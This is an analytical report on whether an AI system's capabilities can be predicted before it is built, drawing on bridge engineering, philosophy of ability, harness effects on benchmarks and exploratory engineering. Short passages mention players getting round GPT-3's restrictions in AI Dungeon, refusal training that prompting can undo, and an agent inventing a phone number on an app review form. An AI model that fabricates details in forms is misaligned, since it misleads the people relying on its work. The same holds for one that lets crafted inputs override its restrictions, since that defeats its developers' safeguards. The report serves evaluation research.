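# Predicting what a general AI system can do, compared with building one

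## The question and the terms it uses

Predicting what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do means saying which tasks it will manage, and how well, before watching it try. Developers want such predictions because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch. Governments want them because some abilities, such as giving useful help with a weapon, are dangerous as soon as a system has them. In most engineering, prediction comes before building, as when an engineer calculates what a structure will carry before construction starts. Developers of today's general AI systems often build a model first and then find out what it can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes new capabilities as often hard to predict even for the developers. The question is whether predicting an ability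 is easier than building a system that has it, and whether the answer changes when the system has to handle tasks that nobody listed in advance.

A road bridge is an easy case for prediction, because an engineer can calculate its strength from its dimensions and materials before it is built. American engineers rate a bridge by subtracting the effect of the permanent loads from its capacity and dividing the result by the effect of the traffic, with safety factors on the terms. If the rating is well above 1, they usually see no need for a load test. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* (2019), a load test at the opening was once a critical step in construction, and bridges in Serbia, Switzerland and France collapsed during theirs. The tests became less important as calculation improved in the twentieth century, though some countries still require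 them. After decades of use, an engineer may know less about a bridge's strength than on opening day, because the bridge has deteriorated and good data on its present condition are hard to get.

The builder of a chess program, by contrast, knows every task the program will face, because the rules of chess define them. The builder can therefore promise legal moves before writing any code. Playing strength is harder to predict, and is usually measured by having the program play many games against opponents of known strength. Years later, the same code on the same machine will play as well as it did, though opponents may have learned its weaknesses, and it will not turn out to have abilities outside chess, such as translating French.

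That sort of discovery does happen with language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that a developer can forecast a model's average success at predicting text quite closely before building it, but can't predict its specific abilities. Once the model exists, the developer knows how it did on the tests somebody thought to run. Other abilities, or whole areas of competence, can stay unknown until a user happens to enter an input that reveals them. Knowledge of a language model therefore keeps growing for as long as people try new things with it, unlike knowledge of a bridge, which tends to be best around the opening and then to decay.

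### Four kinds of claim

"It can add" might mean several things, and they need different evidence. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, makes a convenient example because its record at addition is simple. The largest version has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and Ganguli and colleagues give its accuracy on sums of two three-digit numbers as 80 per cent. Four claims about it are:

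- A lower bound, that a system can do at least this much: GPT-3 can add two three-digit numbers.
- An expected score, its average success on a defined set of tasks: GPT-3 gets 80 per cent of three-digit sums right.
- A single-task prediction, whether it will succeed at one particular task: GPT-3 will answer 417 + 268 correctly.
- An upper bound, that it cannot do more than this: no prompt and no extra software will bring GPT-3 above 80 per cent.

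A few correct answers are enough to establish the lower bound, because a system is unlikely to keep getting three-digit sums right by luck. Bridge engineers do something similar in a proof load test. They put the full load from the design code on the bridge, and if it causes no permanent damage, the bridge can carry at least that much. Estimating the expected score requires a defined set of tasks and a fair sample from it, and the estimate holds only for that set. A score of 80 per cent on three-digit sums doesn't directly show how well the system would do on five-digit ones.

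An accurate average also doesn't tell us whether a system will succeed in a particular case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predicting AI performance as a research field of its own, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have an expected performance of 62.5 per cent. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a passenger who looks at the map or out of the window can predict fairly well whether today's trip will succeed. For two of the cars, no simple pattern in either feature separates the good trips from the bad, so the passenger can only use the average. GPT-3's mistakes in arithmetic could be predictable or unpredictable in the same way. If nothing distinguishes the sums it gets wrong, the best forecast for each sum is "80 per cent likely". On the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between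 forecast and outcome, that forecast scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answers "50 per cent" would score 0.25. Knowing the average more precisely would hardly improve on 0.16.

An upper bound is a claim about every way of using the system, including ways nobody has tried. Engineers can find a bridge's limit by loading it until it breaks, but a language model that fails at a sum may get it right with a better prompt or a calculator. This is the main reason upper bounds are much harder to defend than the other claims.

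### Before training and after it

Any of these claims can be about a model that does not exist yet. In that case, the forecaster has only the planned computing power, data and model size, and the record of earlier models. After training, anyone with access can run the model and test it. Forecasting and testing are different, but easy to confuse. Someone who points out that a test costs far less than a training run is comparing testing with building, which does not show what anyone could have known before training began.

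GPT-3's results on addition show how wide the gap can be. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit sums right, and a version with 13 billion got 8 per cent. A forecaster who had seen only the small versions and extended their trend would have predicted a score near zero for the largest. Once it had been trained, an afternoon of testing was enough to show that it got 80 per cent right.

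Even with testing, prediction is necessary, because nobody can test everything. A company that has tried a model on a thousand tasks still has to predict how it will do on the next one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls such a forecast anticipative if someone makes it before running the system, and uses "reactive" for a check on the output afterwards, such as a filter for harmful text. A reactive check is usually easier, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to build the model.

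### What "easier" could mean

"Easier" could refer to money, time, the knowledge required or the certainty of the result, and the answers do not have to agree.

Testing one ability costs far less money than building a leading model. It is also much faster, since initial training alone takes weeks or months and asking one question takes moments. But a complete inventory of what a general model can do has no obvious end, whereas training does. The bridge and the language model may differ most in the knowledge that prediction requires. Engineers design a bridge using largely the same mechanics that predict its strength, so anyone who can build it can also forecast its strength. A team training a language model needs to know how to run the training, but not how the finished network adds. The team might need to know how the network adds to forecast exactly when that ability will appear.

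Certainty is awkward to compare, because a builder ends up with an object and a forecaster ends up with a probability. It also depends on how much effort the forecaster can afford. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this into its definition. Fix a budget b of data, computing power and so on, and let F_b be all the prediction methods which that budget allows. Unpredictability is then

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)],

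where p̂ is a forecast, v is the actual outcome, S is a penalty for the distance between them (the Brier score would do), E is the average over cases, and the minimum runs over all the methods in F_b. On this definition nothing is simply predictable or unpredictable. A pattern that escapes a cheap method may be plain to an expensive one, although real randomness in the outcomes leaves a penalty that no budget removes. A slightly comic consequence is that a system which fails at everything has Q = 0. Ease of prediction is therefore no merit by itself, and a forecast can be cheap and quick and still say nothing that a buyer or a regulator needed to know.

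### How developers make a general model

The developer first collects and cleans an enormous body of text and other data. In the next stage, pretraining, the developer runs the data through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. Whenever the network gets it wrong, an algorithm slightly changes the strengths (the "weights") to reduce the error, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The pretraining loss is the size of the remaining error on text held back from training, and it is the quantity that developers can forecast well.

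The developer then trains the model further, which may involve showing it worked examples from some field, or rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Finally, the developer adds software around the model, such as prompts, memory, web access, tools, and a routine that tries again after a failure. This report calls that software the harness, though "scaffolding" is also common. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and other components.

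Each stage changes what the system can do. Since January 2025, according to the same review, gains have come increasingly from further training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. This makes ability harder to predict before training, because a forecast based on the size of the pretraining run leaves out the developer's later work, some of which may use methods not yet invented. It also means that a claim about ability should state the conditions of the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) calls for evaluators to record the exact version of the model, its settings, the tools it had and how much computing it could use. Two groups that test "the same model" under different conditions can get different results without either making a mistake.

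### Search and design

A team can build something without knowing what it does. *Search versus design*, Alex Flint's essay on engineering and AI safety, probably gives the clearest explanation of how this happens. It describes two ways to produce an artefact. In design, people build the thing in parts from materials they understand, and they shape each part so that a simple and accurate description fits it. Somebody who builds a shed needs to know that a length of timber is strong and can be sawn, but not how the sawmill cut it. In search, people define a measure of success and set up a process that tries many candidates and keeps those that score well. Nothing in that process favours candidates that a person could understand, so it rarely finds one.

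Flint's example is a program that has to sort lists of whole numbers when one mistake would be fatal. A programmer could write it by hand and reason about every step, or train a neural network with unlimited examples and a perfect definition of the right answer. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would not rely on it, because the tests contained a longest list and a largest number, and nobody knows how the network handles longer lists or larger numbers.

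Pretraining is search in this sense. Success is measured by how well the model predicts text, which developers can track throughout training. The measure doesn't include addition. If a network that can add predicts text slightly better, the search may find one, but developers won't learn from the measure that it can add.

Flint concludes that testing from the outside is adequate only for simple artefacts. That seems right for guaranteeing how a system behaves on every possible input, but too strict for a lower bound on what it can do, which a successful test supports even if nobody understands the mechanism. Designers also can't always predict how their designs will perform. Some bridges collapsed in their opening tests, and a programmer cannot tell how well a chess program plays by reading its code.

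### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system is built for a specified task or domain, such as playing chess or classifying animal species. A general system is meant for many kinds of task, including some that its designers did not list. This is a working definition, and rival ones matter later in the report. The line between narrow and general is also less sharp than these definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general because people can adapt it to a variety of tasks.

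This distinction differs from Flint's, although the bridge is both designed and narrow and the language model is neither. The number-sorting network shows the difference because it comes from search but is very narrow. Its builder cannot explain it but knows exactly what to test it on. The builder of a general system does not have that advantage. As *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out, there is no specification to check such a system against, and no single task or set of tasks on which good performance would be enough to show that it works as intended. A language model may therefore be hard to predict because it comes from search or because of its breadth, and only the second reason concerns generality.

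Building a model into a product with a narrow purpose does not limit what the model can do, either. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon gave GPT-3 further training for fantasy role-play. Players soon found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which in effect made the game a back door to all of GPT-3.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

All four claims concern capability, which is what a system can do under stated conditions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with propensity, which is what a system tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that is very good at assigning staff to jobs but is biased about age or sex. It can produce the best allocation, and does so when those attributes are absent, but it produces a worse one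 when they are present.

The paper also models capability and propensity differently. For capability, it uses a standard model from the theory of testing, in which the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the probability of success. Too much of a propensity such as caution can be as harmful as too little, so the paper multiplies the rising curve by a second one that falls as the propensity increases. The probability of success is then highest in a middle range.

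In one of its illustrations, a system must choose between a red pot and a blue pot to get the most money. If red holds $100 and blue holds $101, a slight preference for red is enough to produce the wrong choice, but if blue holds $200, only a strong preference will. An observer who saw only the first choice might wrongly conclude that the system cannot compare two numbers. Success is good evidence of a capability whatever the system's tendencies, but failure may come from a missing capability or from a tendency that interfered, and the score alone does not show which.

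## What it means for a system to be able to do something

Whether a failed attempt counts against an ability depends on what "can" means, a question philosophers worked on long before anyone tested a language model. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, David Lewis (1976) used the example of speaking Finnish. He could speak it in the sense that his larynx and nervous system would allow it, while an ape's would not. In another sense he couldn't, because he had never learned the language.

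Both statements are true on Lewis's account. Saying that something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which ones, though not always clearly. Speaking Finnish is compatible with the facts about Lewis's anatomy, but not with a larger set of facts that includes his lack of training. Adding facts can remove abilities but never create them, so two people who disagree about what someone can do may only disagree about which facts to hold fixed.

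If the set of facts includes everything, even what actually happens, then nobody can do anything except what they do. Lewis attributes this trick to fatalists. It is fairly easy to see through when applied to people, but more tempting with a language model. The software usually picks each word partly at random, but if a tester fixes the prompt, the settings and the starting point of the random numbers, the model will give more or less the same output every time. Given all those facts, a model that answered 684 to 417 + 268 could not have answered 685. But that isn't what people want to know when they ask whether it can add. Lewis also describes a sniper with a good rifle, long practice and an easy target. If a noise distracts him and he misses, he was still able to hit the target, because some successes take luck as well as ability.

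Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects that compatibility is too weak a test of ability if it means logical compatibility. Logic alone does not prevent a man who has never studied Finnish, or an ape with the wrong larynx, from speaking it, so Lewis's theory would count both as able to. The objection seems right as stated. The natural fix is to also hold fixed the laws of nature, or at least ordinary facts about how people learn languages. People know those facts well enough to leave them unstated, but nobody has an equally good account of which outputs a neural network's weights rule out, so a full list of the conditions does not by itself tell us what the model can do under them.

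### Reliable success if the model tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapt this tradition to language models. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". "Tried" is shorthand and doesn't imply that the model has a will. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that the model was aiming at that task.

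They suggest varying the question to check whether a model has an ability. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. The answer should change if the tester changes 23 to 24, and stay the same if the tester only rewords the question as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model first told to output 57 whatever the question will also answer correctly, but it will still output 57 when the numbers change, so its correct answer is no evidence that it is adding.

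In the full definition, the model is the trained network alone. The background conditions are everything around it, including the prompt, the method of picking words, the tools and any filters. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its attempts succeed reliably across the questions that test the task. Requiring reliability excludes lucky guesses. A program that picks every word at random could produce a correct proof, but we wouldn't say that it can do mathematics.

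Counting only attempts excludes correct answers that come from something other than the ability. BERT, an earlier language model, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given statements. Much of its success came from rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the statements. When researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer, its performance fell. A system can also answer correctly from memory, and Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

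Suppose a model receives the bare question "What is 417 + 268?" and continues with another quiz question, as if completing a worksheet. When the prompt includes a few solved sums, it gives the right answer, and it keeps doing so for new sums. According to Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the model could add all along, and its earlier outputs don't count because they weren't attempts at addition. This partly explains, in their view, few-shot prompting, the practice of putting solved examples before the question. With chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, the model attempts the sum with or without the steps but succeeds more often with them. It still counts as able to add, because one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds is enough.

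That result fits how we judge people's abilities. An antiques expert does not lose the ability to spot a forged vase when the light is bad. The result also means that, as with lower and upper bounds, an ability is easier to establish than to rule out.

Refusals are harder to account for in this analysis. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually makes attempts rarer without removing the capability, and that a suitable prompt or a little further training can undo it. But suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt ever led to an attempt at hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and under the analysis it would then have an ability that nobody could get it to use. They accept that this is a problem. Under their possible amendment, a model can do something if it has an available action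 that would typically lead to the result, and availability depends on how probable the relevant outputs are. This gives a more sensible answer about the perfectly trained model, but it makes the definition of capability depend on the model's tendencies, which the original definition was supposed to keep separate.

The definition also leaves open how reliable a model has to be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes two thresholds for the probability of success under a given computing budget. Below a tiny value ε, success is practically impossible. Above a chosen value δ, the model has the capability, and between the two it succeeds sometimes but not dependably. The choice of δ matters a good deal. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

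1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 3 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts will produce at least one success about 95 per cent of the time. Someone who can easily check every answer may call that an ability, but someone who has to act on the first answer will not.

Even at a fixed threshold, a single failure is weak evidence that a system lacks a capability. An answer might be marked wrong because the question was ambiguous or because the marking software misread a correct reply. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of test items that share similar conditions.

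### Three readings of the same question

A shop's chat assistant is a modern version of Lewis's example. Suppose the shop has instructed it to reply only in English. As shipped, it can't speak Finnish. If a programmer with access to the underlying model removes the instruction, adds examples of good Finnish and lets the model revise its drafts, it speaks Finnish haltingly. After further training on a large collection of Finnish text, it speaks fluently. "Can it speak Finnish?" therefore has different answers for the system as shipped, the same model with the best known harness and budget, and the model after further training.

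The shop's customers need to know what the system can do as shipped. Someone who worries about misuse needs to know what a determined user could get the model to do with better software and more computing power. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can train the model further, so the relevant abilities are those of the further-trained version.

Harding and Sharadin say that further training, strictly speaking, creates a new model. They still count the result as indirect evidence about the old model if the extra training is very small compared with the original training, and they suggest using the amount needed as a measure of how hard a capability is to elicit. Some limit on further training is necessary, because without one we would be asking what a network of that size could learn instead of what this particular network can do.

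Even the system as shipped can be hard to identify. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes changes OpenAI made to published scores after launching its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. The score of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a test called ExploitBench went from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent. The higher score came from a reasoning setting that OpenAI does not sell, so it may be accurate without describing anything a customer could use.

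### What a different harness can change

In a well-known early case from computer security, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the buffer overflows in the first results from CyberSecEval 2. Buffer overflows are flaws that let a program write data beyond the memory set aside for it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how Project Naptime then put a new harness around the same model, without changing its weights. The model exploited 71 per cent with a single attempt at each, and 100 per cent with several attempts. The rise from 5 to 71 per cent is the better measure of the harness's effect, because the 100 per cent also reflects the extra attempts. Anyone who had taken the first score as GPT-4 Turbo's limit would have been wrong by a factor of 20.

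Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for the same effect across many published techniques. They sorted the techniques into five groups: tools, prompting, scaffolding (the programs that organise a model's work), selection among several candidate answers, and the generation of better training data. Gains on coding and mathematics tests are hard to compare, so the researchers converted each into a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute a model would have needed to improve as much without the technique. This gain was more than 5 for most of the techniques and more than 20 for some. Where a technique required further training, it typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run.

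Davidson and colleagues ran no new experiments, and each multiple holds only for the benchmark it came from. A technique with a multiple of 20 on one task may not help on another. Still, the multiples give a rough idea of how much a forecast misses if it counts only the original training run.

Recent models depend on their harnesses too. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. A model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with that baseline.

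OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises a long history instead of cutting it. The score rose to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number. It also measured its length limit in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) instead of characters, though it argues that this made little difference. But it is plausible that the two changes raised the score,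 because OpenAI trains the model to work with its earlier reasoning available and sells it that way.

ARC Prize itself then tested the next model both ways. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score on games that are not public was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, which retains its reasoning and uses compaction, its best was 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize published both figures on the day of Astra's launch, along with results for every setting of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model works through before it acts:

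| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost to the nearest $1,000, Standard | Cost to the nearest $1,000, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
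| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The choice of harness mattered more than the effort setting. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. With the Standard harness, the cheapest run scored best, and low effort did worse than no reasoning effort. A forecaster who assumed that ability rises steadily with spending would have predicted the results in this table badly.

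According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. TNW admits that its coverage mixed up the two by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

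Harding and Sharadin would probably give more weight to the higher figure. They argue that identical conditions can hold one model back more than another, so a fair comparison of capabilities should let each model work in conditions that suit it, as long as those conditions don't give it the answer. The Provider Adapter seems to meet that requirement, because it preserves what the model has already worked out and adds no knowledge of the games. The Standard score measures something narrower, which is how well Astra performs when it has to rely on its own notes.

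The boundary is less clear in another of ARC Prize's tests, in which a harness called PRO-LONG let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra built a small set of programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human players didn't have a code interpreter or a scratch pad. Harding and Sharadin likewise suggest that very complex software around a model may amount to a new model. TNW mentions a harness from the chip maker Nvidia with which Claude Opus 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, went from 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. How much of that improvement is due to Claude depends on how much Nvidia's software contributed. The two results also aren't on the same scale, because clearing a level is easier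 than clearing it as efficiently as a person.

### Budgets and repeated attempts

The effect of a budget is easier to see in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 of the hundreds of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To pass, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. Five AI systems attempted the problems without human help, and GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation behind the benchmark, gives each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

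This is an expected score under unusually clear conditions, but we can infer little from it about Astra's chance of solving any single problem. Astra might have had about a 3 per cent chance on every problem and been lucky twice, or it might be certain to solve those two and have no chance at the other 66. One attempt at each problem cannot distinguish these cases. Fifty more attempts at each could, because Astra should then solve about 53 of the 68 in the first case and still only two in the second. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Epoch AI records solutions from its official runs separately from those found in its other attempts. This is the right practice, because a success after many tries supports a lower bound but should not raise the score for a single try.

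By late October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the problems as solved, with or without AI. These solutions show that not all of the problems were far beyond reach, though they don't show that Astra could have solved them.

Sometimes a system can already do something, but nobody has asked it to. When OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open problems in mathematics, other people gave some of the same problems to models already on sale. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable both then proved one of the results, the existence of nonsofic groups (a question in abstract algebra), in their ordinary chat interfaces. If that is right, the models already had the ability when they were released. Their proofs would not quite repeat Astra's achievement, though, because the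 later users knew which problem to try and had reason to think it could be solved.

### How benchmarks err in both directions

So far, better test conditions have mostly revealed more ability than the first test did, but scores can also be too high. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI agents (models with software that lets them act over many steps) can do in practice.

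Benchmarks can overstate a model's ability because a task defined precisely enough to mark automatically is also defined precisely enough to train for. Developers increasingly train on tasks that resemble benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so a model may do well on the test without having the broader ability. Benchmarks also leave out much of the mess of real work, such as unclear instructions. They can understate ability too, when an agent that could do the job scores badly because it meets a CAPTCHA, reaches a limit on requests or gets stuck on an awkward button. Cost also limits what can be tested. One experiment in which agents built a C compiler, a large program that translates code for a computer to run, cost about $20,000, which is too expensive to repeat for hundreds of tasks.

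Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose adding a few long tasks in real settings, with experts reading the record of what the agent did and people stepping in when an obstacle is unrelated to the ability being tested. In their first trial, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which included signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in forms and passing Apple's review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where some login details were. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for the review form, which was visible in the record but would not have shown up in a pass-or-fail result.

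The paper says such trials aim to find the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve, meaning their best performance under favourable conditions. In this report's terms, that is a lower bound, because agents might do more with a better harness. The result also comes from only one run. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single success may say little about a typical attempt, that human help makes it hard to tell who did what, and that results on the live internet are hard to reproduce. They recommend reporting the success rate for a given amount of money or number of attempts where possible.

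### What a prediction has to specify

A prediction that names no conditions cannot be checked. Suppose somebody had predicted in August 2026 that OpenAI's next model would be able to score above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. That model, Astra, scored above 90 per cent with one harness but not with the other. More data about Astra would not show whether the prediction was right, because the forecaster never said which run would count. The prediction "Astra will score above 90 per cent on the non-public games, with the Standard harness, at maximum effort" would have been false, but it could have been checked because it specified the conditions.

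A forecast's conditions can be broad. "Somebody will get this model to prove one of the 68 conjectures in Lean by the end of the year, without changing its weights and for less than $10,000" allows any harness and any number of attempts within the budget, and one verified proof would confirm it. A forecast of an expected score needs more detail, including the set of tasks, the number of attempts and how much help people may give. Lewis advised anyone using the word "can" to choose which facts to hold fixed and then keep to that choice. A forecaster has to do the same before the results come in.

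This is hardest for a model that doesn't exist yet, because much of its harness may not exist either. Forecasters can tie the prediction to today's software, which makes it easy to check, but it may describe a system nobody will use. Or they can predict what the model will do with the best harness anyone builds by a certain date, which is closer to what buyers and regulators want to know. They then also have to predict how much effort programmers will put into getting more out of the model.

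## Describing a machine's abilities before anyone can build it

Some predictions about machines that nobody could build at the time have turned out right. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that known physics would let somebody write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin by shrinking the pages 25,000 times. He calculated that the small dots in its printed pictures would still be about 32 atoms across, which was more than enough to reproduce them. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, report that Israeli scientists in 2007 printed the Hebrew Bible, a much shorter text, on an area smaller than a pinhead.

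The engineer Eric Drexler later called this kind of work exploratory engineering. He used the name in an essay, *Exploring Future Technologies* (1991), and discussed the method in an appendix to *Nanosystems* (1992), his book on machines that would build products atom by atom. An engineer designs a device that established physical law permits, leaving wide margins wherever a number is uncertain. If the design still works when all those numbers take unfavourable values, a device of this kind can do at least what the design does, even if nobody yet knows how to manufacture it.

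An analysis of a machine nobody can build yet gives a lower bound on what such machines can do. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes Drexler's aim as "to describe lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". Muehlhauser and Hibbard instead say that exploratory engineering studies the "ultimate limits" of future devices, which sounds more like an upper bound. Drexler's version is easier to defend. In a passage from a later book, quoted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, he compares a design to a statement that begins "there exists", which one working example proves. A law of physics covers all systems, so one counterexample refutes it. An upper bound on a kind of machine is like such a law because it has to hold for designs nobody has thought of.

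A lower bound also doesn't require the best design. *Nanosystems* describes a computer made of tiny sliding rods and estimates its error rates and energy use. Drexler expected electronic computers on that scale to be faster, but the rods were easier to analyse. If the rod computer would work, engineers with the same tools could do at least that well.

The method may assume better tools, but it must rely on existing science. Drexler's appendix rejects any device that needs a material stronger than any that scientists know or can describe with accepted models, even though such a material might exist. *Theoretical Applied Science* (Szabo, 1994) excludes wormholes because the physics is too new, and dramatic improvements in weather forecasting because they would need a theory nobody has.

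Drexler says that if a model might be wrong by 10 per cent for reasons nobody understands, an engineer can simply add a 50 per cent margin. This works only if the engineer knows which quantity might be wrong. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was strong enough to withstand the steady push of winds much faster than 40 miles an hour, but in 1940 a wind of about that speed destroyed it by making the deck twist, which the designers had not allowed for. Designers are more likely to miss such an effect in a kind of machine that nobody has built than in a bridge.

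Drexler's atom-by-atom factories remain in dispute partly for this reason. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that they could not work, and in a 2006 review the US National Academies found it difficult to predict the speeds and error rates such systems would eventually reach. Phoenix, who supports Drexler, argues that anyone who calls the machines impossible should identify a specific error, and that a scientist who finds none should say "I don't know". That seems reasonable, but "I don't know" is much weaker than the lower bound the designs were meant to establish.

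Even a sound design gives little indication of when anyone will be able to build it. The economist Robin Hanson, who admires *Nanosystems*, makes this point in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He agrees that physical law allows the factories, but notes that they could still take several more centuries of steady progress. He guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book.

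### Rockets before spaceflight

Drexler's favourite precedent is early spaceflight theory. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he says that engineers in the early twentieth century understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. They lacked the expertise and metalworking techniques to build large space vehicles, but those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

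The main calculation uses a formula that the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

Δv = v_e ln(m₀/m₁).

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, v_e is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after it burns its fuel. By modern figures, reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and a kerosene engine's exhaust leaves at about 3 kilometres per second. A single-stage rocket with a mass of 100 tonnes at launch would have only 4.4 tonnes left after burning enough fuel to reach orbit. If its tanks and engines have a mass of 10 tonnes, it cannot reach orbit.

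Suppose the rocket has three stages, each of which supplies a third of the speed and then drops away. The tanks and engines of each stage make up a tenth of the rocket's mass when that stage ignites. After each burn, 35 per cent of that mass remains, and 25 per cent is left once the empty stage drops away. About 1.6 tonnes reach orbit. If the exhaust is 10 per cent slower than expected and the tanks and engines are 50 per cent heavier, the rocket still delivers about 0.4 tonnes, which is more than the 84 kilograms of Sputnik, the first satellite.

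A calculation like this shows that some rocket can reach orbit, without predicting when one will, what it will cost or what people will do there. Many early rockets exploded, but those failures don't refute the claim that some rocket can reach orbit. The negative result about the single-stage rocket is less secure because it depends on the mass of the tanks and engines. Making them light enough would overturn it.

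### Turing's two results

Szabo calls theoretical computer science the first major academic form of exploratory engineering, with an abstract computer in place of the laws of physics. In 1936, several years before anyone had a working general-purpose computer, the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. A finite table specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next.

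Turing then gave the table for a universal machine, which reads another machine's table from its own tape and carries out the instructions step by step. With this design, he established a very broad lower bound on what one fixed machine can do: whatever any machine of this type can do, if it has enough tape and time.

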